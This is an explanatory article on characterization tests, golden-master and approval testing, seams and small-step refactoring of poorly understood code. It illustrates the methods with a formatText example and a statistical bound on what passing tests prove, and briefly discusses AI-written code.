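# Characterization tests and safe modification of code nobody understands

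## What it means to change code that nobody understands

A characterization test is an automated test that records what software currently does, whether or not that is right, so that programmers can tell if a later change alters its behavior. The consultant Michael Feathers coined the term and described the practice in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004). Programmers use these tests when they must change code whose authors have left and whose reasons nobody remembers. They record the behavior first, then restructure the code in small steps and rerun the tests after each one. A competing rule, which programmers call Chesterton's fence after a parable by the English writer G. K. Chesterton, forbids removing anything without knowing why it was put there. The two approaches conflict whenever the code has good tests but nobody knows why it was written.

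### Behavior, tests and oracles

A program's behavior is what people can observe it doing for given inputs: its outputs, side effects (such as changes to a database), timing and failures. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a research survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counts configuration settings and database contents as inputs, along with anything a user types, and includes running time and even power consumption among the observations. A test supplies some of these inputs, observes some of the results, and passes or fails.

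A test needs a standard for passing or failing, and testers call whatever supplies that standard an oracle. The term dates from William Howden's work in 1978. In a 1981 passage quoted by DevelopSense, Howden listed tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements as possible oracles. Barr and his coauthors define an oracle D as a function that maps a sequence of inputs and observations to true or false, and they compare it with an imaginary oracle G that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) implies D(a)). In general no oracle is both. An unsound oracle can let a fault through, and an incomplete one can reject a program that behaved properly. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors the miss and the false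 alarm, and concludes that an oracle is only a fallible aid to a decision.

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. Programmers look for regressions by running the existing tests against the new version, which, as Barr and colleagues point out, assumes that the previous version can serve as the oracle. Characterization tests take this assumption to its limit by treating whatever the old code did as acceptable, so they pass when an old bug remains and fail when someone fixes it.

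Most changes are meant to affect only a small part of what a program does. Drew University's *Notes from Working Effectively with Legacy Code by Michael Feathers* lists four reasons for changing software: adding a feature, fixing a bug, improving the design and using fewer resources. The first two alter a small part of the behavior, and the last two should alter no outward behavior. The old version is therefore the right standard for nearly everything the program does.

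### Why code outlives the people who understood it

Spinellis (2006), in *Book Review*, recalls Lehman and Belady's observation from the 1980s that programs in real use must keep changing to stay useful, and that their structure grows more complex as they change unless somebody works to prevent it. *Methodology for development of scientific software and test frameworks* (2022), which draws on software for physics experiments, warns that rewriting old code from scratch would destroy the knowledge that earlier programmers had built into it and would add far more bugs. It recommends leaving the old code almost untouched and writing an interface through which new modules can reach it. The claim about bugs is a judgment from practice, without measurements behind it, but it explains why organizations keep code that nobody enjoys working on.

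Programmers also leave or forget what they knew. According to *Code Digital Twin* (2025), much of that knowledge was never written down, including arguments settled in meetings, workarounds found during incidents, and assumptions that seemed too obvious to record. Its example is a "temporary" performance shortcut that a running system has come to depend on and that a new maintainer has no way to recognize. Finding the original programmers may not help much. *Virtual Laboratories* predicts that, even with unlimited time to talk, they would have forgotten the answers to most questions about a piece of old code. Knowledge that somebody recovers also tends to be lost again. From two surveys and eleven interviews, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) concluded in *Maintaining Mental Models* that developers spent great effort working out how code functioned, by exploring it and interrupting their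 teammates, and then kept what they learned only in their heads.

### The dispute over "legacy code"

Programmers call such code legacy code, but they disagree about what the term means. *Machine Learning and Evolutionary Computing for GUI-based Regression Testing* (2018) gives the everyday meaning as code that is hard to change because part of the system is obsolete and no longer supported. In his preface, Feathers describes two other common meanings, code that came from somebody else and tangled code that one has to change without really understanding it. He sets both aside and defines legacy code as "simply code without tests", however clean it may be.

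He defends this definition on practical grounds. In his experience, few teams have code so clear that they can foresee every effect of a change, and even those teams seem to work more slowly without tests than similar teams work with them. He also likes the definition because it points to a remedy, since a team can write the missing tests but usually cannot bring back the people who left.

*What is Legacy Code?* takes the same side and cites an equivalent definition by James Shore, "Code we're afraid to change". It describes a life-critical application from 2002 with 17,000 tests that ran in under 15 minutes. The team told newcomers that a mistake might kill someone, but that they could make any change they thought appropriate if they ran the tests before committing it. This is good evidence that a newcomer can work safely behind a strong set of tests, but weaker evidence about abandoned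 code, because the people who wrote the application and its tests were still there.

*Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code* describes the opposite case, Rhino Mocks, a library for building stand-ins for parts of a program during testing. The programmer who wrote both the article and the library reports that just under 1,000 tests exercise between 95% and 100% of the library's code. They all still pass, and he is confident that he wouldn't break anything by accident. But nobody had committed a change for about a decade, and the library will not run on modern systems. Adapting it would require expertise in how it generates code while running, which he would have to relearn. He concludes that "legacy" describes the state of the team and has little to do with the state of the code. By his estimate, a feature that would ideally take X effort takes 2X to 3X when the team knows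 the code but has no tests, and 10X or more in a legacy project. A second feature might take 2X and 5X respectively. These figures are one experienced programmer's guesses, but Rhino Mocks is an unusually clean example because its tests survived intact after the knowledge of its code was lost.

The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. Feathers wants a team to be able to notice when a change breaks something. The creator of Rhino Mocks can already do that, yet he still cannot easily make the change he needs. His tests specify how a modernized version must behave, but they do not show him how to write it.

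An essay that borrows the title of Feathers's book, *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, takes a middle position by defining legacy code as code with insufficient tests. Its author admits to sometimes discarding a change because checking whether it broke anything would take more work than the change was worth. The amended definition is sensible, but it still depends on understanding the code, because how much testing is sufficient depends on which behaviors matter, and a team that has forgotten how its code works will struggle to judge that. Feathers's own side does not hold strictly to tests either. The blurb for his book at CMCrossroads counts code that its owners do not understand as legacy code, and the book's chapter *I Don’t Understand the Code Well Enough to Change It* acknowledges that changes would go more smoothly if people understood what they needed to. Spinellis calls Feathers's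 definition idiosyncratic but praises its clarity of purpose. He added in 2006 that there was no empirical evidence yet on the risks and practicality of adding tests to legacy code.

Legacy code can be defined more broadly as code that people must change without being sure what it does. This definition covers the examples on both sides. Missing tests or missing knowledge can each cause that uncertainty.

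### Three things a maintainer may know

"Understanding the code" can mean at least three things, which are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a program reads a day's temperatures from a weather station, drops every reading of exactly 0.0, averages the rest, adds a calibration constant from a settings file and writes the result.

Ana has never opened the code. She ran it on a file containing 4.0, 0.0 and 8.0, and it wrote 6.3. She knows what the code does for that file, and she could turn her observation into a characterization test. But she doesn't know that one line drops zeros, so she can't predict what would happen if someone deleted it.

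Ben has read the code, but he has never run it and cannot open the settings file, so he could not have predicted 6.3. He does know that deleting the line would lower the output for Ana's file by exactly 2.0 degrees, because the average would fall from 6.0 to 4.0 and the unknown constant cancels out. He does not know why anyone wanted the zeros gone.

Carla, who used to run the station, asked for the zeros to be ignored because the sensor sent 0.0 whenever it lost power. She has never seen the program and does not know whether it drops the zeros or replaces them with the previous reading.

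Ben has understanding-why, which is knowledge of how the behavior would differ if parts of the code or its circumstances were different. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward's work on scientific explanation. Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would change if the conditions changed, which answers "what if things had been different" questions. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire, whose strength is E = λ/(2πrε₀), where λ is the density of charge, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature. Someone who can derive this from Coulomb's law, the basic law of electric force, can also work out the field for a wire bent into a loop or flattened into a sheet. The explanation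 leaves out the wire's color because repainting the wire would not change the field.

Woodward ties such questions to interventions, which are changes to one factor that affect the outcome only through that factor. Scientists often struggle to arrange a clean intervention, but programmers can come close by editing one line, keeping everything else the same, and rerunning the program. This makes understanding-why easier to get for code than for most things.

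It also comes in degrees. Woodward calls a generalization invariant over the range of changes under which it continues to hold. Hooke's law, for instance, holds for a spring until someone stretches it too far. If Ben knows only that deleting the line lowers the output, he will be wrong on a frosty day, when counting the zeros raises a negative average. He does better if he knows that, for a file with n nonzero readings whose mean is m, plus z zeros, deleting the line changes the output by −zm/(n + z). For Ana's file, that gives −(1 × 6)/3 = −2.0. The formula also holds on frosty days and fails only when every reading is zero, since the existing program then has nothing to average.

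Carla knows the design reason, which is the purpose someone had in adding a piece of code. People use "why" both for what she knows and for what Ben knows, which causes confusion. A design reason may be lost or obsolete, or may never have existed, as when a line is there by accident. Suppose the station has since bought a sensor that leaves failed readings blank. A reading of 0.0 now means that it is freezing outside, so the line that drops zeros distorts the winter averages, and deleting it would be a repair. Ana's test would still fail, and Ben could calculate the size of the change without knowing whether it was an improvement.

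Working programmers seem to lack all three kinds of knowledge, especially the reasons. In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers asked developers at Microsoft which hard questions about code they had recently faced, and sorted the 371 questions that 179 of them reported into 21 categories. The largest category, with 42 reports, was rationale, which included nine versions of "Was this intentional, accidental, or a hack?" Another 32 questions were about what code does or is meant to do, and 21 were about the implications of a change, the nearest match to Ben's knowledge. These counts reflect what people at one company remembered as hard, not how often each question comes up. An observational study, *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, found a similar pattern. Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 developers in 90-minute sessions and identified 21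 types of information that they looked for. The developers' most frequently unanswered questions included why code had been implemented in a particular way, and design knowledge mostly existed only in coworkers' minds.

### Can tests stand in for the rest?

Characterization tests preserve a sample of Ana's knowledge. It is unclear which of the three kinds of knowledge a safe change needs, and whether enough tests can make up for lacking the other two. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) gives an optimistic answer. Anyone can rerun a set of tests a day or a year later to check what the code does "without a human reader". If a test fails because the world has changed, the failure prompts a fresh look at the world, followed by new code and a new test. This could fail at the weather station, where Ana's test uses a stored file. The test would keep passing after the station replaced its sensor, so nothing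 would prompt anyone to look.

AI-written code, meaning code that a language model or coding agent mostly produced, makes the question pressing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave that figure in April, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve the code. Somebody once understood the old physics code, but nobody may ever have understood a piece of AI-written code, because an engineer can approve a change without being able to answer Ben's questions or Carla's.

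Some of this code trains other AI models. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anyone who took over the fastest version would be working with a program rewritten by a machine, and their main assurance that it still works would be a fixed set of checks. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

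Faults that crash a program are the easiest to catch because, as Barr and colleagues note, recognizing a crash requires no specification or knowledge of what the program is for. But faults in machine-learning code often don't cause a crash, and the program runs to the end and produces a somewhat worse model.

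## How characterization tests and refactoring under test work

Feathers described the method in a 2002 paper, *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, two years before his book of the same title. The paper uses "test covering" to mean a set of tests that covers a small area of a system just well enough to show when somebody has changed its behavior. If the tests reveal that some existing results are wrong, Feathers treats that as a separate job.

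He asks for more thorough tests when a system is already in use, because people usually depend on what it does. For unreleased code, he is willing to do some refactoring before writing tests, because nobody knows whether the code is correct anyway, and he expects the refactoring to add few bugs compared with the number the tests will later uncover.

### From the planned change to the tests

The programmer starts with a desired change and finds the places in the code that would have to be edited. If there are several ways to make the change, Feathers prefers the one that touches the fewest places, even when another would give a better design, because putting a large area of code under test can take an enormous amount of time.

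The second step is to look for what he calls an inflection point, a narrow interface through which any effect of the change must pass to reach the rest of the program. His example, adapted from Martin Fowler's book *Refactoring*, is software for a video rental store. It consists of classes, units of code that bundle data with the procedures (called methods) that work on it. The Customer class relies on the Rental, Movie and Pricer classes, and the rest of the program gets prices only by calling Customer's methods. Someone who wants to change the pricing can write tests for Customer alone, because any change in what Pricer does will either show up there or have no effect on the application.

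Feathers then supposes someone adds a class called Inventory, which keeps a list of all the movies and prints a report. Prices can now reach the output through Inventory as well. Tests on Customer still catch every effect of a change to Rental, but they can now miss effects of a change to Pricer or Movie, even though adding Inventory involved no edits to either class. He warns against relying on existing design diagrams to find such routes, because they rarely show everything that uses a class.

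The third step is to cover the inflection point with tests, which usually means first detaching the code from its dependencies. The programmer then makes the change a little at a time, running the tests often, and finally cleans up the code that the tests cover. Feathers usually starts the cleanup by moving pieces of long methods into their own methods. When several methods use the same data, he considers moving them into a new class.

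### Seams

Detaching the code is often the hardest part. In the video store, a test cannot create a Customer without supplying a CustomerView, the part that displays customers on the screen, and everything the view needs. Feathers avoids this by turning CustomerView into an interface, which is a list of methods with no code behind them. The real view implements the interface, and the test supplies another implementation whose methods do nothing.

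The Archiver is harder to remove. Each Customer creates its own archiver, which records the customer's actions and would make the tests extremely slow. The line that creates it is in Customer's constructor, the code that runs whenever the program makes a new Customer. Feathers moves the creation into a new method:

```java
// before, in the constructor
archiver = new FileArchiver(name);

// after, in the constructor
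archiver = makeArchiver();
```

In the ordinary program, `makeArchiver` creates the same FileArchiver as before. For the tests, Feathers writes a subclass of Customer called TestingCustomer, which overrides `makeArchiver` to return a NullArchiver that does nothing. The tests can then run the rest of Customer's code without archiving anything.

This edit creates a seam. *The Seam Model*, a chapter in Feathers's 2004 book, defines a seam as a place where a programmer can alter a program's behavior without editing the code at that place. Every seam has an enabling point, where somebody chooses which behavior to use. Here the seam is the call to `makeArchiver`, and its enabling point is the line in the test that creates a `TestingCustomer` instead of a `Customer`.

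The chapter calls this an object seam and describes two other kinds. With a link seam, the programmer changes the build settings so that the program uses a substitute library or class. The original line in Customer's constructor already had a link seam, because a programmer could make Java load a different class named FileArchiver. With a preprocessing seam, available in C and C++, the preprocessor replaces one piece of text with another before the compiler reads it. A substitute can also record what the program does. In one of the chapter's examples, a design program calls a graphics library to draw figures, and normally the only way to check the result is to look at the screen. If a substitute library stores each drawing command in a list, a test can check the commands instead.

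All of this involves editing code that has no tests yet. Programmers should have tests before they change code, but they often have to change the code to add the tests. Feathers calls this the Legacy Code Dilemma in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*. His answer is a catalog, in the book's last chapter, of edits simple enough to make without tests. He thinks mistakes are unlikely in most cases if programmers follow the steps carefully, but he doesn't claim that the edits are completely safe.

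The Archiver edit works in Java but can go wrong in C++. Feathers warns in the 2002 paper that a C++ constructor that calls `makeArchiver` runs Customer's own version even when the program is creating a TestingCustomer. The C++ code would look equivalent to the Java code, but the tests would still use the real archiver. Feathers gives two ways around this, but a programmer has to know about the problem to look for them.

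### Writing one test

Once the code runs in a test, recording its behavior takes little skill. In *Characterization Testing*, a later blog post, Feathers starts with a test named "x" because he does not yet know what the code will do. The test gives a function the input `plain text` and asserts that the result will be null, Java's word for no value. This is almost certainly wrong, so the test fails, and the failure message shows that the function returned `plain text`. He pastes that value into the test as the expected result, reruns the test to see it pass, and renames it `doesNotChangeUntaggedText`.

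He admits that this feels like cheating, since he never had to think about what the right answer was. But the test will now fail, as intended, if a later change makes the function return something else.

The deliberately wrong assertion also checks the test itself. Programmers quite often write a test that cannot fail, for example by comparing a value with itself, and they may not notice if it passes the first time. ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) treats the first run as an experiment, with the prediction that the test will fail. If it passes, something is wrong with the test. Its author worries that someone who then edits the assertion to make it pass could turn it into one that always passes. He sometimes writes the correct assertion first and then breaks the code to see the test fail. One of his tests made three assertions about a restaurant's reservation system,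 so he broke the code in three different ways, each time checking that the failure came from the line he expected and then restoring the code. Mutation testing automates much the same idea.

### The formatText example

The function in Feathers's post is called formatText. It seems meant to strip the tags out of web text, such as the `<b>` and `</b>` that mark the beginning and end of bold type, but Feathers calls its logic ad hoc and probably broken. It works like this:

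1. Start at the first character, and copy characters to the output one by one.
2. At a `<`, stop copying and move forward to the next `/` or `>`.
3. If that character is a `>`, move forward 1 more place. If it is a `/`, move forward 4.
4. Copy the character at the new position, unless the text has ended, and carry on from there.

Feathers pins two inputs, `plain text` and `<>`. Suppose that a programmer adds a third, `<b>hi</b>`, which returns `hi`. The obvious way to simplify the function is to replace all of it with one line that deletes every `<`, the next `>` and anything in between. In Java this is `text.replaceAll("<[^>]*>", "")`. All three tests still pass, but the two versions do different things:

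| Input | Old function | One-line rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| `plain text` | `plain text` | `plain text` |
| `<b>hi</b>` | `hi` | `hi` |
| `<>` | nothing | nothing |
| `<b>hi</b> you` | `hiyou` | `hi you` |
| `<em>hi</em> you` | `hi you` | `hi you` |
| `<code>hi</code> you` | `hie> you` | `hi you` |

In the fourth input, the slash is at position 6, counting from zero. The function moves forward 4 places to position 10, the `y` of "you", so it never copies the space at position 9. The third input didn't reveal this problem because it ends with the closing tag, so the jump from its slash goes past the end of the text without skipping anything that should be copied.

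A jump of 4 is right for tags with two-letter names, such as `<em>`, but it drops a character after one-letter tags and leaves part of longer tags in the text. A programmer who chose `<em>hi</em> you` as the fourth test would have seen all four pass and felt safer. Reading step 3 closely is a much better way to choose inputs than adding more examples like the first three.

Test names can mislead as well. Feathers uses the name `removesTextBetweenAngleBracketPairs` for a test that checks only the input `<>`, which has no text between the brackets. The name describes a general rule, which the function breaks in the last row of the table, where part of a tag survives.

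The output `hiyou` looks like a bug because two words have run together, but it might go to a search index that ignores spaces, or to another program that someone adjusted long ago to put the space back. Whether it is a bug depends on the context, which is why Feathers calls a similar question about `<>` a trick question. As a new programmer, he once fixed a bug and then heard complaints from users who had relied on it. He concludes that a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification.

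He advises leaving a test in place if nobody has established that the behavior it records is a bug. The 2004 book, in a passage quoted by alvarogarcia7, adds that the programmer should mark the test as suspicious and find out what effect a fix would have. For formatText, this means adding a test that expects `hiyou`, with a note that it looks wrong. The one-line rewrite will then fail that test. The programmer can either restructure the function so that it still drops the space, or find out who uses the output and fix the spacing in a separate change. Both take longer than accepting the rewrite, but they prevent anyone from changing the behavior unknowingly.

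### Golden masters and approval tests

Writing tests one at a time is slow for a large program, so programmers can instead compare its output with a golden master, the stored output of a trusted version. Codurance's *Testing legacy code with Golden Master* (2012) suggests generating a few thousand random inputs, running the code on all of them before changing it, and saving the outputs. Reusing the same random seed reproduces the inputs, so after each edit the programmer can rerun the code, compare the results with the saved ones, and undo the edit if they differ. Feathers had the same idea in 2002, when he wrote that he was eager to try generating sample data with scripts but had not yet done so.

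Approval testing is the same technique with tools that make it convenient. SE Radio's *Llewelyn Falco on Approval Testing* (2023) introduces Falco as the creator of approval tests. In *Add Approval Testing to Your Toolbox*, Smith (2022) explains that the tool writes the code's output to a "received" file and compares it with an "approved" file, which is empty at first. The test fails, and the programmer looks at the difference and approves the output by copying it into the approved file. The tool can also generate combinations of inputs. Smith gives it six possible point totals for each of two tennis players, and it records the program's output for all 36 pairs, which is enough to run every line of his scoring code.

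Other names for the technique include snapshot tests and locking tests. Understand Legacy Code's *What's the difference between Regression Tests, Characterization Tests, and Approval Tests?* prefers "approval" because it reminds people that someone accepted the output and may later decide to change it. But people often get into the habit of updating the stored file whenever a test fails, without understanding what changed. The article says this is common with snapshots in Jest, Facebook's testing library, and lets bugs through.

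Stored outputs need some cleaning before comparison. A receipt that prints today's date will fail its test tomorrow, so programmers remove dates and anything else that varies for unimportant reasons. Deciding what is unimportant takes some knowledge of the program. If the tests ignore every date on a receipt, they will also miss a change that makes the dates wrong.

The Code Whisperer's *Surviving Legacy Code with Golden Master and Sampling* compares good small tests to a red light that flashes as soon as the programmer makes almost any mistake, and a golden master to a pink light that flashes for really obvious ones. A long-running program may have millions of possible outputs, and the stored files contain only a sample of them. The author takes larger samples when he is more worried about breaking something, and accepts that the tests will slow him down.

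The method also makes little sense for new code written to find an unknown answer. Leth (2026), in *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, describes a program he wrote to read a food diary and list the foods that might be causing someone's symptoms. He thinks approval testing is a good tool for legacy code that somebody is about to refactor, but for new code of this kind, he writes, it "just takes today's guess and protects it". He instead invented diaries in which he had already decided which food was to blame and checked whether the program could find it.

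People have recently started using approval files to check the work of coding agents. In *Approved Fixtures*, lexler points out that an AI can write tests much faster than anyone can review them, and proposes putting each input and its expected output together in a readable file. A person then checks the test machinery once and afterward reviews only the files. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarizes a similar proposal by Matteo Vaccari, who wants to keep the agreed behavior in data files partly because it is easier to stop agents from modifying them. Both depend on a reviewer who can tell whether an expected output is right. Someone who inherited `formatText` could review `hiyou` in a readable file and still not know what to do about it.

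### Running both versions on live traffic

Another way to get realistic inputs is to run the old and new versions side by side on real users' requests. GitHub, a code-hosting company, built a tool called Scientist for this. GitHub's *Scientist* explains that the tool runs both versions in random order, compares their results and running times, and records any difference. Users always receive the old version's answer, so a mistake in the new one does not affect them. The company says ordinary tests were not enough because a complicated system has more cases than anyone can write tests for, and because years of bugs leave faulty records in the database that no test author would think to invent. Users get used to how the old code handles those records.

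GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how an engineer used the tool to replace the code that merges two sets of edits to a project. He started by comparing the old and new code on 1% of requests. Most of the early mismatches occurred when the old code timed out and the new code finished, and most of the rest came from timestamps. He then raised the share and spent four days fixing differences. Finally, the experiment ran on every request for 24 hours without a mismatch or a slow case. In total, it compared tens of millions of merges.

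The article describes three kinds of merge in which the two versions really disagreed about the result, and the old code was wrong in two of them. In one of those two, the old code reported success on a file full of unresolved conflicts. It returned the number of conflicts as its exit code, but the system kept only the remainder after division by 256. This file had 768 conflicts, which is 3 × 256, so the exit code became 0, meaning a clean merge. A characterization test of that case would have recorded the broken file as the expected output.

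This is the most impressive case for the method so far, with a critical piece of code replaced in about five days of part-time work. But it is not a case of changing code that nobody understood, because the engineer had led development of the new merge library for three years and had reviewed its merge code thoroughly. After Scientist found the mismatches, the engineer and his colleagues had to trace both programs, and in one case read the manual, to work out which version was wrong. A team without that knowledge would have had the same list of mismatches and could only have made the new code copy the old code's mistakes.

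GitHub warns against using Scientist on code with side effects, because two versions that both write to the same database can corrupt it. Vinted's *Boldly refactoring complex code* (2015), which describes a similar system at an online marketplace, similarly warns that both versions must be safe to run more than once. A day of matching results is also weak evidence about code that runs only at the end of the tax year.

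An old version can even serve as the oracle for a complete replacement in another language. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that one group used AI to build a working copy of the GNU Cobol compiler in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. He did not know how good the original compiler's tests were, but he notes that anyone with access to an existing program can use it to build a test suite.

### Refactoring in small steps

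Characterization tests make refactoring safer. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines refactoring as restructuring software through a series of changes that make it easier to understand and modify without altering its observable behavior, though programmers often use the word for any cleanup. Each change in the series is also called a refactoring. Fowler argues that small changes are less likely to go wrong, and that the system keeps working after each one, so programmers are never stuck halfway through a large reconstruction. Small steps also make failures easier to diagnose, because if the tests passed two minutes ago and fail now, the cause is almost certainly in the last few lines edited.

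formatText can illustrate a step that preserves behavior. Steps 2 and 3 of the function, which find the end of a tag and move past it, could go into a method of their own called `skipTag`. The new method receives the text and the current position and returns the new position, and the main loop continues from there. The same calculations happen in the same order on every possible input, so the output is the same too, including the missing space in `hiyou`. Programmers call this refactoring Extract Method, and many editors can do it automatically.

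The next step looks just as harmless. The function reads the current character into a variable called `c` at the top of its loop, then reads it from the text again at the bottom to copy it. A programmer might remove the second reading and copy `c` instead. The test for `plain text` then fails, because the original code declares `c` as a whole number and Java now writes out character codes, beginning with 112 for "p". When the programmer changes the type of `c` to a character, the tests pass for both inputs that Feathers pinned, `plain text` and `<>`.

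The edit is still wrong. When the function skips a tag, its position moves, but `c` keeps the `<` from before the move, so the input `<b>hi</b>` now returns `<i`. Only the third test detects this, though someone who noticed that the position changes between the two reads would have found the error without a test.

In his 1992 doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, William Opdyke tried to make such steps safe by giving refactorings preconditions, which are facts about the program that must be true before the change for it to preserve behavior. For instance, replacing the second reading with `c` requires that the position not change between the two readings, but in formatText it does change.

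Preconditions can depend on code far from the edit. In *The Seam Model*, Feathers creates a seam by giving a C++ class a method that has the same name as an existing global function and calls that function. He writes that this "should preserve behavior", and usually it will. But if a subclass already has a method with that name and the same parameters, objects of that subclass will start running that method instead of the global function. The programmer has to look for such a subclass elsewhere, because the class being edited doesn't show whether one exists.

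It is also somewhat unclear what counts as observable. The Code Whisperer's *What Is Refactoring* concedes that, strictly speaking, almost any nontrivial edit risks changing something that somebody could observe. Even calling `skipTag` might take slightly longer than running the same lines in place. Programmers therefore have to decide which observations matter. An extra microsecond wouldn't matter for most uses of `formatText`, but GitHub's engineer treated slow merges as failures even when the results were right.

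The same advice now appears in instructions for working with AI. Real Python's *How to Refactor Python Code With an AI Agent*, a November 2026 tutorial, tells programmers to check that their tests pin the behavior and then let the agent apply one refactoring at a time.

### Where effects go and which inputs matter

People can follow this method without knowing why the code exists, and much of the time without knowing how it works, but they need to know where its effects go. In the video store example, adding one class can give those effects a second route out of code that the tests seemed to cover. Global variables, which any part of a program can read or change, are another common problem. According to the 2002 paper, if a programmer forgets to reset one before each test, the tests can affect one another and may not be testing what the programmer thinks they are.

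Sometimes all the effects come together only at the outer edge of the system, with its screens, databases and outside libraries. Feathers recommends broad "smoke tests" there, which run the system as a whole. He reports from experience, without measurements, that inflection points are often easier to find in badly structured code than in good code, because the parts of badly structured code share less with one another.

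They also have to know which inputs matter, and automatic generation helps less with this than it might seem. Ten of the 36 tennis scores that Smith's tool records, such as 8 points to 2, can never occur because the game would already be over. Pinning them does little harm, but a programmer who later changes how the code handles an impossible score will have to investigate a failing test for no good reason.

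Random inputs would be a poor way to find the missing space in formatText. Suppose a programmer generates 3,000 random strings of 20 characters, drawn evenly from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard. About 570 will contain a `<`. The old function and the one-line rewrite will disagree on most of those, usually because the old function deletes everything after an unmatched `<` and the rewrite keeps it. Each string has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a one-letter closing tag with something after it, so there is only about a 3% chance that any of the 3,000 will. The programmer would have to look through hundreds of failures, nearly all on text no user would type, and the mistake that affects ordinary bold text would probably not be among them.

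In *Golden Master legacy testing*, Martinsson (2014) found that random data worked very well for a small practice program whose only input was a random number generator. Where random data is not feasible, he suggests capturing data from production. For formatText, a few pages of real web text would reveal the missing space almost immediately, if somebody knew where the function's text came from and could get it.

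## What a passing test suite proves, in logic and probability

Suppose the programmer who wants to rewrite `formatText` gets real web text, runs the old function and a new version on 2,000 pieces of it, and finds that the outputs match every time. If those pieces are a fair sample of what the function will receive, the two versions are unlikely to differ often in use, though the test doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

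### Agreement on the tested inputs

Matching test results prove that two programs behave the same only if the tests include every possible input, though a single mismatch is enough to prove that they differ. If the tests leave any inputs out, a program could look up the expected answer for each tested input and return nonsense for the rest. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a 1969 conference that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," as quoted on ploeh blog.

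Testing every possible input is occasionally feasible. Smith's 36 pairs of tennis scores would be a complete test of a scoring program that accepted no others. But `formatText` accepts any string of 20 keyboard characters, of which there are about 4 × 10³⁹, as well as longer strings.

Otherwise, drawing conclusions about untested inputs requires some knowledge of the code. If both versions multiply a number by one constant and add another, then agreement on two different inputs guarantees agreement on all of them, because only one straight line passes through two points. The tests can't show that the programs have this form, so somebody has to read the code to establish it.

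Engineers who work with physical materials can often rely on continuity. A beam that holds ten tons will normally hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers can't assume this of software, because its output can jump between neighboring inputs and its failures come from particular combinations of events, without an excessive load as a warning sign. For example, `formatText` handles `<b>hi</b>` correctly but mishandles it when a space and another word follow.

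### The 3/n bound

Let p be the share of inputs in real use on which the two versions differ. One input drawn at random shows no difference with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all match with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

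| Inputs compared, all matching | 95% upper bound on the rate of differences | Differences per day at that rate, for a program that handles a million inputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 29,500 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | about 1,500 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how trustworthy the rewrite was before testing.

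Other fields use the same arithmetic. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. For software, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, an international safety standard. For a system at the highest safety level that must respond to occasional emergencies, the table lists 300,000 failure-free responses for 95% confidence and 460,000 for 99%. The first figure corresponds to a bound of 1 failure in 100,000 responses.

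Someone refactoring can often make n large with little effort, because the old version supplies the expected answers. At 100 comparisons a second, 3 million take a little over eight hours. However, the bound only covers how often the versions differ, not how serious the differences are, and a difference on one input in a million could still corrupt a customer's records.

### When the bound fails

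The formula requires inputs drawn at random from real use, and most characterization tests don't use inputs chosen that way. A programmer might write 100 short texts, each with one bold phrase at the very end. The one-line rewrite of `formatText` would match the old function on all 100, and the formula would give a bound of about 3%. If a third of real texts have a bold word in the middle of a sentence, the two versions will differ on at least a third of real texts.

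Inputs chosen by hand after a close reading of the code may still find a difference sooner. But if they all pass, there is no way to calculate from them how many differences remain.

Past use may also be a poor guide to future use. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will complete 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Their other example is a program with a counter that cannot go above 65,535. It works 65,535 times in a row, which would give a bound of about 1 failure in 22,000 uses, and fails on the next use because the counter wraps around to zero. They add that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that any of them can run for two hours.

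Real inputs are not necessarily independent. If 1,900 of the 2,000 texts come from one customer who formats everything the same way, the sample contains much less information than its size suggests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a nuclear plant's protection system as an example to study what happens when assessors allow for doubts about independence. They concluded that assuming independence can make the results extremely optimistic.

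Daniels and Tudor distrust many statistical models of software reliability altogether because of such problems. That seems too strong for a function like `formatText`, which keeps no memory between calls, so a fair sample of texts is enough. A program with memory would need a fair sample of whole histories of use, and few teams could collect 2,000 independent ones.

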